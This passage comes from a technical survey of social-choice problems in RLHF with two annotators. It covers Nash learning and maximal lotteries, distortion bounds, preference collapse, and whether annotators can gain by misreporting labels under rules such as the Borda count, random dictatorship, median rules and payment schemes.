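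In practice both players also pay the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it by fixed-point equations, which here become

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β).

Nash learning amounts to ordinary tuning in which a response's reward is its chance of being preferred to one of the model's own answers. The Borda count instead measures a response's chance of being preferred to an answer from the dataset.

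On a summarisation task judged by PaLM 2, a large Google model, one version of Nash learning beat standard RLHF about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't quite fair, since the two methods relied on different learned models. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) avoid retraining. They sample several answers from the existing model, compare every pair with a preference model, solve the game for that small set and draw the final answer from the solution. On a similar summarisation task, this matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

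### Firm annotators with equal weight

If two equally weighted annotators never waver and are never indifferent, a lottery is maximal exactly when it uses only Pareto-optimal responses.

One direction of the proof is short. M(a, b) is 1 if both annotators prefer a, −1 if both prefer b, and 0 if they disagree. If a is Pareto-optimal, M(a, b) is not negative for any b, so a lottery over Pareto-optimal responses can't lose to any alternative.

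For the other direction, suppose p gives some probability to a response a, even though both annotators prefer another response b. Let q be p with that probability moved from a to b. Replacing a with b never improves an opponent's result, because if both annotators prefer some response to b, they also prefer it to a. And b does strictly better than a when the opponent is a itself. So q beats p, and p isn't maximal.

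For two firm annotators, the game therefore decides between answers only when both annotators agree. In the bread question, always short, always medium and every mixture of the three answers are all maximal. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which Nash solutions must mix several responses if no response beats all the others. The paper assumes that no two responses tie, and notes that this always holds with an odd number of labelers. Two equally weighted annotators tie on every pair they disagree about, so the guarantee of a mixed solution doesn't apply to them.

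With the penalty, the equilibrium depends on the reference policy. If every response is Pareto-optimal, every comparison between policies comes out at exactly ½, so policies differ only in their penalty and the equilibrium is the reference policy. If some responses are not Pareto-optimal, the equilibrium approaches the maximal lottery closest to the reference policy as β shrinks. This lottery is the reference policy with those responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

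One clear benefit of ignoring contested pairs is that adding a slightly worse paraphrase of the short answer shifts the model towards the short answer much less. With reward training at β = 0.1, adding the paraphrase made the model write the short answer 99% of the time. In the penalised game with the same β and a uniform reference policy, the model writes the short answer 37% of the time, the paraphrase 5%, and the medium and long answers 29% each. (The two values of β aren't strictly comparable, because the game measures everything in chances of winning.) As β shrinks further, the three original answers approach a third each.

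### A small majority takes everything

The tie breaks as soon as one annotator has more weight. If S supplies a share w of the votes and w is above one half, S's favourite beats every other response. Any lottery that sometimes chooses something else loses to it, so the only maximal lottery always picks S's favourite. Raising S's share from 49% to 51% therefore switches the model from always picking the other annotator's favourite to always picking S's. The penalty makes this change more gradual. With β = 0.1, a uniform reference policy and a 51% share for S, the model gives S a short answer 36% of the time and a long one 31% of the time.

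Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this respect for majorities as a strength. In their example, two of five people rank colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red has the highest Borda count, with 7 points to blue's 6, so reward training favours red. The maximal lottery always picks blue, which a majority likes best. But these five people form two groups, and blue is the smaller group's last choice, whereas red is that group's first choice and the larger group's second. Random dictatorship would pick red 40% of the time and blue 60%.

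In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity to weights when they used lotteries to rank whole language models. Across all votes on the leaderboard LMArena, the maximal lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much worse with speakers of some languages. They propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over a range of possible group weights. In their test, the robust lottery spread its probability over four models and raised the lowest win rate among the language groups.

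If two firm annotators have different favourites, a robust lottery that allows for every possible weight is an even coin toss between those favourites. Judged by S, the lottery's strongest opponent is S's favourite, which wins unless the lottery picks that same response. The same holds for L, so the lottery does best by giving each favourite a probability of one half. It never picks a compromise, even one that both annotators rank second.

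### Noise brings the middle answer back

Wavering breaks the tie between S and L. In the first bread example, medium beats both short and long in 61.1% of comparisons, so the only maximal lottery always picks medium. In the penalised game, medium's probability is only 36% at β = 1, because the strong penalty outweighs its win-rate advantage of just 0.11. At β = 0.1 the probability rises to 60%. In the second example, medium loses to both short and long, and every mixture of those two is a maximal lottery.

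More generally, when two Bradley–Terry annotators have equal weight, the response with the higher average utility wins any direct comparison, as noted earlier. The response with the highest average therefore beats all the others, and the maximal lottery always picks it. Cycles are impossible because averages can always be ranked. For two such annotators, Nash learning without a penalty is therefore better than reward training at finding the response with the highest average utility. In the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues, the winner under reward training depended on how often developers sampled the third response, but the maximal lottery picks the second response regardless.

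When there is no tie, the model mixes answers only if the annotators have unequal weights and their labels are noisy. In the cycle from the section on voting, where S gives 60% of the labels but L is more consistent, the maximal lottery is 41% short, 18% medium and 41% long. With two equally weighted annotators, Nash learning usually settles on a single answer or, if both are perfectly consistent, copies the reference policy's behavior, despite its reputation for preserving diverse preferences.

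### How much average utility can be lost?

Distortion is the worst-case ratio mentioned earlier, the best achievable average utility divided by what a method achieves. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers a to b with probability σ(κ(u(a) − u(b))). (They write β for κ, which describes how consistent people are and has nothing to do with the penalty.) The distortion of Nash learning is then at most

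(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)),

however developers sample the comparisons and however strong the penalty is. For reward learning without a penalty, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of this.

| κ | Chance that the best possible response beats the worst | Nash learning | Reward learning, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | at most 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | at most 4.30 |
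| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | at most 25.0 |

For large κ, the worst-case distortion of reward learning without a penalty is at least about κ. If the policy must also stay close to a reference policy, its distortion can grow exponentially with κ, even with only two groups. For example, one of three responses may be common in the comparisons but very rare in the reference policy. The reward model then scores the other two mainly by how they compare with that response, and may rank them in the wrong order. The tuned policy can hardly ever write the rare response, so its distortion depends almost entirely on how the other two are ranked.

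No method can beat the Nash bound if each person gives only one label and there are many responses. In an example with κ = 4, 17% of people have utility 1 for response a and 0 for every other response, while the remaining 83% have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for every other response. The labels then split 50–50 on every pair, although a has an average utility of 0.17 and the others 0.083. Because the labels don't distinguish a from the others, a method that picks among a hundred such responses will almost always get about half the possible average utility.

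This example relies on unequal groups. With two equal annotators who are equally noisy, Nash learning without a penalty maximizes average utility, as shown above, so its distortion is exactly 1. This guarantee no longer holds if each annotator always picks the response they value more. Suppose S values a at 1 and b at 0, while L values a at 0 and b at 0.01. Always choosing b is then a maximal lottery, but its average utility is only a hundredth of the highest possible.

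An even coin toss between the two annotators' favourites has a distortion of at most 2, whatever the annotators' weights and consistency. Each annotator gets their favourite at least half the time, and so gets at least half of their maximum utility. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore at least half of the best possible average. For firm annotators, this bound is far better than the Nash bound, which exceeds 2 once κ is above about 3.8. However, developers have to know both favourites to use the coin toss.

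Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study the case where the model knows which groups a user belongs to. If two equally common types of user have utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two responses, any fixed lottery between the responses has an average utility of ½. Giving each type its favourite raises the average to 1. If the groups are separate, developers can run Nash learning on each. For overlapping groups, they give an algorithm that keeps one lottery per group and mixes the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to. With enough data, the algorithm meets the Nash bound for every group at once, and its distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite that the penalty allows.

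They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. With the new algorithm, the distortion for the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random with no training. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Random answers did much worse this time, at 1.74 compared with 1.07 for the new algorithm and 1.36 for Nash learning, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. So variety can protect a small group from a majority's taste, but only if all the options are reasonably good.

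### Training that collapses onto one answer

Reward training tends to eliminate a mixture of answers even when developers want one. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a case where 51% of preferences favour one response and 49% favour another. The reward model correctly scores the first response slightly higher, but a policy trained only to maximise reward then produces that response every time. They call it preference collapse when the minority's preference almost disappears.

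The penalty prevents this extreme but introduces its own bias. At β = 1, the tuned policy's odds of writing one answer rather than another equal the odds in the labels times the reference policy's odds. If 60% of labels favour the short answer over the long one, but the reference policy writes the short one only 5% of the times it writes either, the tuned policy writes it 7% of the time. In tests with Llama-2-7B, the reference policy usually assigned one of two sampled answers a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because their lengths differed.

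Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety. Their preference matching maximises

E[r(y) − log π(y)], with y drawn from π,

and the solution is π(y) ∝ e^(r(y)), so a 60–40 split in the labels becomes a 60–40 split in the answers. Applied to all possible texts, the bonus would also favour nonsense, so they restrict it to responses that the reference policy finds reasonably probable. On a measure of how far a model's choices between two answers differ from the reward model's, the method lowered the score from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

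With pooled labels, preference matching reproduces the taste of the imaginary single annotator, who chooses medium 44% of the time in the first bread example, so it does not produce random dictatorship. Adjusting the payoffs in Nash learning won't generally produce a chosen mixture either. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth function of the pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy.

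Collapse also happens when two answers earn exactly the same reward. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that the penalised optimum keeps equally good answers in the same proportion as the reference policy, yet trained models still become less varied. Part of the cause is visible in a single training step. If a policy has one adjustable score per response, a small step in the direction of higher expected reward changes the log odds of a against b in proportion to

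π(a) · (r(a) − r̄) − π(b) · (r(b) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. When a and b have equal rewards above the average, this is positive if the policy already writes a more often. An initial lead of 51 to 49 therefore grows for as long as the model still writes worse answers.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, mostly for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, and scales by the inverse of an outcome's probability to counteract the advantage of already common answers. It lists a strong penalty, early stopping and more random sampling as the usual defences. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety if the starting model is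 good enough, but lowers accuracy in training.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to respond in several distinct modes, an approach that suits two known annotators well. Developers could add a code for S or L to each prompt, train the model on the matching reward, and draw the code at random when the model is in use. It would then do no harm if training collapsed the model onto one answer for each code, because the random draw happens outside training.

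### For and against alternating

In the second bread example, both annotators gain from alternating. Each gets a utility of 1 from the medium answer and an average of 2 from a coin toss between the short and long answers. In the first example, as shown earlier, both prefer the medium answer to the toss. For mirror-image annotators, pooled training ranks the medium answer first exactly when both prefer it to a coin toss. The compromises of pooled training are therefore better than commonly thought, provided that the fitted utilities also hold for gambles.

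However, a mixture obtained by maximising a weighted sum is sensitive to small changes in the weights. In the second example the sums for short and long are equal, so the model writes both. If S's weight rises to 51%, then at β = 0.01 the model writes about 3,000 short answers for every long one. Random dictatorship would produce the short answer 51% of the time, as would maximising Nash's bargaining product with the same weights as exponents, a disagreement point of zero and no penalty. Developers who want to serve both sides in proportion to their weights need an objective that rewards sharing, or an explicit lottery.

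A lottery makes the model inconsistent. Someone who asks the same question twice may get two sentences the first time and six paragraphs the second. That is harmless for the length of an answer about bread, but it matters a good deal when, for example, S wants the model to refuse a risky request and L wants it to comply. If a coin toss decides each response, anyone who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one full answer, so the lottery would give S almost nothing. Drawing once per user instead of once per response would prevent this only if people couldn't open new accounts.

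Tossing a coin on every question also misses chances for the annotators to trade, with each giving up the questions that matter less to them. Suppose getting their preferred length is worth 3 to S on cooking questions and 1 on science questions, and the reverse for L. With one question of each kind, coin tosses give each annotator a total of 2 on average, while letting S decide on cooking and L on science gives each 3.

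Developers could find out whether S and L would gain from alternating by showing them all three answers and asking whether they would rather always get the medium one or get one of the other two by coin flip.

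## Do annotators have a reason to misreport?

Annotators who care how the finished model behaves and know how developers will use their labels can often get a model they like better by giving false labels. A rule for combining labels is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Strategyproof rules for two people exist, but they usually exclude good compromises or leave the outcome to chance. There is much less evidence about whether real annotators misreport for this reason.

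### Burying the other person's favourite

Suppose S ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and L ranks them B, A, C. Under the Borda count, A and B tie with three points each and C gets none. If S reports A, C, B instead, A wins with three points to B's two. If L also misreports, giving B, C, A, all three responses tie with two points, even though both annotators think C is worst.

With pairwise labels, S has to change only one answer, by picking C over B. The next table covers the case where the two annotators give equal numbers of labels, each always answers a given comparison the same way, and the developers use a small β and a uniform reference policy.

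| Who misreports | A over B | A over C | B over C | Tuned model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 100% | 100% | A or B, equally often |
| S | 50% | 100% | 50% | A |
| L | 50% | 50% | 100% | B |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% | A, B or C, equally often |

In the last row, every response gets the same reward, so training leaves the reference policy unchanged. The model writes C a third of the time, even though the one thing S and L agreed on was that C is the worst response.

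Suppose S values A at 1, B at 0.4 and C at 0, while L values B at 1, A at 0.4 and C at 0. S then does better by ranking B last, whatever L does. S gets 1 instead of 0.7 if L is sincere, and 0.47 instead of 0.4 if L misreports. The same holds for L, so both misreport and get 0.47 each, although they would each have got 0.7 if both had been sincere. If the second choice is worth more than 0.5, the best reply to a misreport is to be sincere, so each annotator has to guess whether the other will be sincere.

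Burying a rival can also backfire. If L really ranks the responses C, B, A, sincere reports produce a three-way tie. If S instead moves B to the bottom, C wins, which is S's worst result.

### A sharply tuned policy makes misreporting pay

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude from their Borda theorem that annotators may have an incentive to misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on pooled labels is strategyproof if each annotator always labels the same comparison the same way. The two results are compatible because they concern different uses of the same reward.

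Wojtowicz and colleagues judge a model by its choices between pairs of responses, using the same mix of pairs as in training. The model picks y over z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). The equation behind the Borda theorem then implies that each response wins exactly as often in the model's choices as in the labels. S's false label leaves A's number of wins unchanged and moves half a win from B to C, so it can only make S worse off.

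A small β, by contrast, magnifies any difference in reward. S's false label puts A's reward 0.76 above B's. At β = 0.1, the model then writes A 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, it writes A 59%, B 28% and C 13% of the time, and S gains only if B is worth less than about 0.41. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that shares them.

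Even in the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the guarantee fails if annotators' choices are noisy, because an annotator can then gain by exaggerating. More decisive labels always give an annotator more influence, so someone who would normally pick the short answer 73% of the time gains by picking it every time. Developers would struggle to detect this, because an annotator who exaggerates looks just like one with a firm preference.

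### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

Replacing the Borda count with another voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that pick exactly one response from the annotators' rankings. If annotators may have any ranking and at least three responses can win, every such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship. With two annotators, this means the winner is always S's favourite among those responses, or always L's.

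A natural two-person procedure can give one annotator a reason to misreport. L strikes one response off the list, and S picks from the rest. The developers carry this out using the reported rankings, removing the response L ranks last and selecting the one S ranks highest among the rest. S can't gain by misreporting, because S already gets the best of what remains, but L can. If S ranks A, B, C and L ranks B, A, C, and both report sincerely, the rule removes C and selects A. If L instead ranks A last, the rule removes A and selects B, which L prefers.

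The condition of three possible winners matters because, with only two, developers can keep one response unless both annotators prefer the other. Under that rule, neither annotator can gain by lying.

In 1977, Allan Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that choose a response at random, with probabilities that depend on the rankings. He again allowed any ranking without ties, and required that misreporting never raise an annotator's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with their true ranking. Every such rule is a lottery over rules that each either use only one annotator's ranking or choose between two responses fixed in advance. If the rule must also pick a response whenever both annotators rank it first, it must be a random dictatorship, which selects an annotator with fixed probabilities and returns the response that annotator ranks first.

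Random dictatorship is strategyproof because S's report matters only when the draw selects S, and S then gets whatever S names. The version with fixed pairs is strategyproof for a similar reason. Developers could draw two responses at random, use the one that both annotators prefer, and toss a coin if they disagree. Each response then wins with a probability proportional to its Borda count, so the Borda count is strategyproof when it sets the odds instead of picking the winner. However, this rule often draws two poor responses. If both annotators rank 100 responses in the same order, it picks the best one only 2% of the time.

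### The price of random dictatorship

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility. When two annotators want opposite things, for example, a strategyproof rule can't favour whoever claims to care more, because both would then exaggerate. Whatever odds the rule sets, one annotator gets their favourite at most half the time. If that annotator cares far more than the other, the average utility is at most about half of what it could be. An even coin toss between the two favourites guarantees half, by the factor of 2 in the previous section, so no strategyproof method has a better worst case.

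Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude, more harshly, that the loss from random dictatorship has no upper bound. They measure utility as a gain over choosing at random, so one annotator's gains can cancel the other's losses. Suppose S cares a great deal about short answers, L cares equally about long ones, and both care slightly about accuracy. Either annotator, as dictator, gives up accuracy to get the length they prefer. On average, the gains and losses from length cancel, and both annotators lose the accuracy they wanted.

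Their tests on real choices were less discouraging. On four datasets, including comparisons of language model responses by 2,387 annotators, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best achievable total. But on the language model data, it left some annotators worse off than random choices would have.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that more rules are strategyproof when utilities are linear in a set of features and each choice between two responses can be settled separately. For example, developers could let S decide all cooking questions and L all science questions, as in the trade described earlier. But they have to fix this division in advance, because both annotators would claim to care about every topic if the division depended on how much they claimed to care.

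### Length and the power of the default

Single-peaked preferences allow a better solution. Suppose annotators disagree only about how long answers should be, and each has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that taking a median can then be strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can gain by misreporting their ideal. With two annotators, the developers add a fixed default length and take the median of the three numbers.

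If S wants 10 tokens, L wants 40 and the default is 25, the target is 25. S would like a lower target, but reporting any number below 25 changes nothing, and reporting a number above 25 raises it. Likewise, L can't raise the target by reporting a different number above 25, and reporting a number below 25 lowers it.

The average of 10 and 40 is also 25, but averaging gives both annotators a reason to exaggerate. S could report 0 to lower the target to 20. L could then report 80 to raise it to exactly 40, and S could not lower it again, because an answer can't be shorter than zero tokens.

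The median rule gives 40, L's ideal, when the default is 60, and 10, S's ideal, when the default is 5. Whoever sets the default has real power, because a default between the two ideals becomes the target, and a default outside them makes the nearer ideal the target. But the target always lies between the two ideals, so no default can produce a length that both annotators would want to change in the same direction. Moulin's result also implies that if developers want a strategyproof rule that keeps the target between the ideals and treats the annotators alike, they can choose only the default.

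If S is a group of 60 people and L is a group of 40, the median of their 100 reports is 10. This median needs no default, but the smaller group has no influence on it.

### Training on a median

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to linear rewards, with features such as brevity or the number of examples. They first show why adding the rewards gives annotators a reason to misreport. Suppose S cares only about brevity and L only about examples. Response a scores ½ on both features, while response b scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on examples. The totals are 1 for a and ¾ for b, so a wins. If S pretends to dislike examples as much as L likes them, the totals become ½ and ¾, and b wins. S's utility rises from ½ to ¾, and L's drops from ½ to 0. In a similar example, the same false report also benefits S under max-min training.

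The method estimates a separate set of weights for each annotator and takes the median weight for each feature. It then tunes the policy for the worst case within the margin of error, and it involves no payments. The gain from misreporting is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per annotator, so this bound shrinks as annotators label more. The proof assumes that developers can adjust each feature of the model's answers independently, which is doubtful for text.

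The method suits large groups better than pairs. Part of the bound on how much average utility it loses shrinks only as the number of annotators grows. The proof also treats the median as one of the reported values. With two annotators, the median is usually defined as the average of their reports, which either one can shift by exaggerating.

With a fixed default of zero for every weight, neither annotator could gain by misreporting. The model would promote a feature only if both want more of it, and suppress it only if both want less. But it would ignore any feature that only one of them cares about, which in the case above means both brevity and examples.

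### Charging for influence

Another standard remedy in economics is to charge each participant for the loss they cause the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt it to training on a sum of rewards with the usual penalty. They prove that without payments, a group benefits from misreporting under most circumstances, for example by giving its least-liked responses an even lower score.

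The three-response example from the section on welfare functions shows how the charges work if we treat its rewards as amounts of money and leave out the penalty. S values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, and L values them at 0, 1.5 and 2. A has the highest total, so it is chosen. Without S, the choice would be C, which is worth 2 more to L than A, so S pays 2. L pays nothing, because A would be chosen without L too. If L multiplies its reported rewards by ten, B is chosen instead. L gains 1.5 but has to pay 4, the amount that S loses, so exaggerating leaves L worse off.

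With these charges, truthful reporting is best for every group, whatever the others report, and no group is charged more than the model is worth to it. But the charges measure strength of preference by willingness to pay, which favours the rich. Calculating them also takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less training, such as comparing the final model with checkpoints saved during training, but these weaken the guarantee. The method doesn't extend to Nash's product or max-min, because neither is a sum with a separate term for each group.

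Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2-7B with two simulated groups, one that valued harmlessness and one that valued humour. A group could get a better model by overstating its size or reporting more extreme rewards, but the charges cancelled the advantage. The scheme could work for the kind of customer it is intended for, such as two hospitals or company departments that share the cost of a model. It probably wouldn't work for contractors, because they expect to be paid for labelling and wouldn't expect to pay for influence over the model.

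### Paying annotators to be careful

Most research on paying annotators is about how to reward effort. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a bonus for annotators who do well on hidden test questions with known answers. In an experiment with 90 people, realistic test questions separated careful from careless annotators better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses a similar scheme that fails only if annotators can identify the hidden test tasks with certainty.

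These bonuses can't make S and L honest about their disagreement. A good test question has an answer that nearly everyone accepts, which rules out the questions on which S and L differ. S could answer every test question correctly, collect the bonus and still dishonestly mark down L's favourite answers. Including contested questions would be worse, since annotators would then lose the bonus for disagreeing with the developers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes giving more weight to people who prefer the answers of a model known to be stronger. S would then lose influence for sincerely preferring the weaker model's answers because they are shorter.

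*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes for questions without a known answer. One pays people when their answers match, which rewards two annotators with opposite tastes for hiding their conflict. A related scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted, but it needs many respondents. These schemes also generally assume that people care about the payment and not about what happens to the model.

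### Do real annotators do this?

The strategic annotators in these studies are mostly theoretical. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators try to steer the policy, and Sun and colleagues simulate the misreports. The experiment with test questions measured how carefully annotators worked, so it provides little evidence about whether they misreport strategically.

Labels can also be unreliable when annotators aren't misreporting strategically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A payment or voting rule that makes honest reporting the best strategy can't fix this problem, because these annotators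 have no settled preference to report.

Contractors also have limited knowledge and control. To bury a rival safely, S has to know roughly how L ranks the responses, how the developers combine the labels and how strongly they tune the policy. The developers also choose which pairs S sees. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions for InstructGPT, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cutoff when hiring. An applicant whose false labels pushed agreement below 75% risked not being hired.

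Exaggeration requires much less knowledge. An annotator can always pick the response they slightly prefer, and a group can overstate its size, without knowing anything about the other side. The risk is therefore greatest with two organised groups that know each other's views and have a stake in the model. Developers could simulate misreports before collecting labels and measure how much each side would gain. In their discussion of auctions run by neural networks, An and Du warn that a weak search for profitable lies makes a rule look safer than it is.
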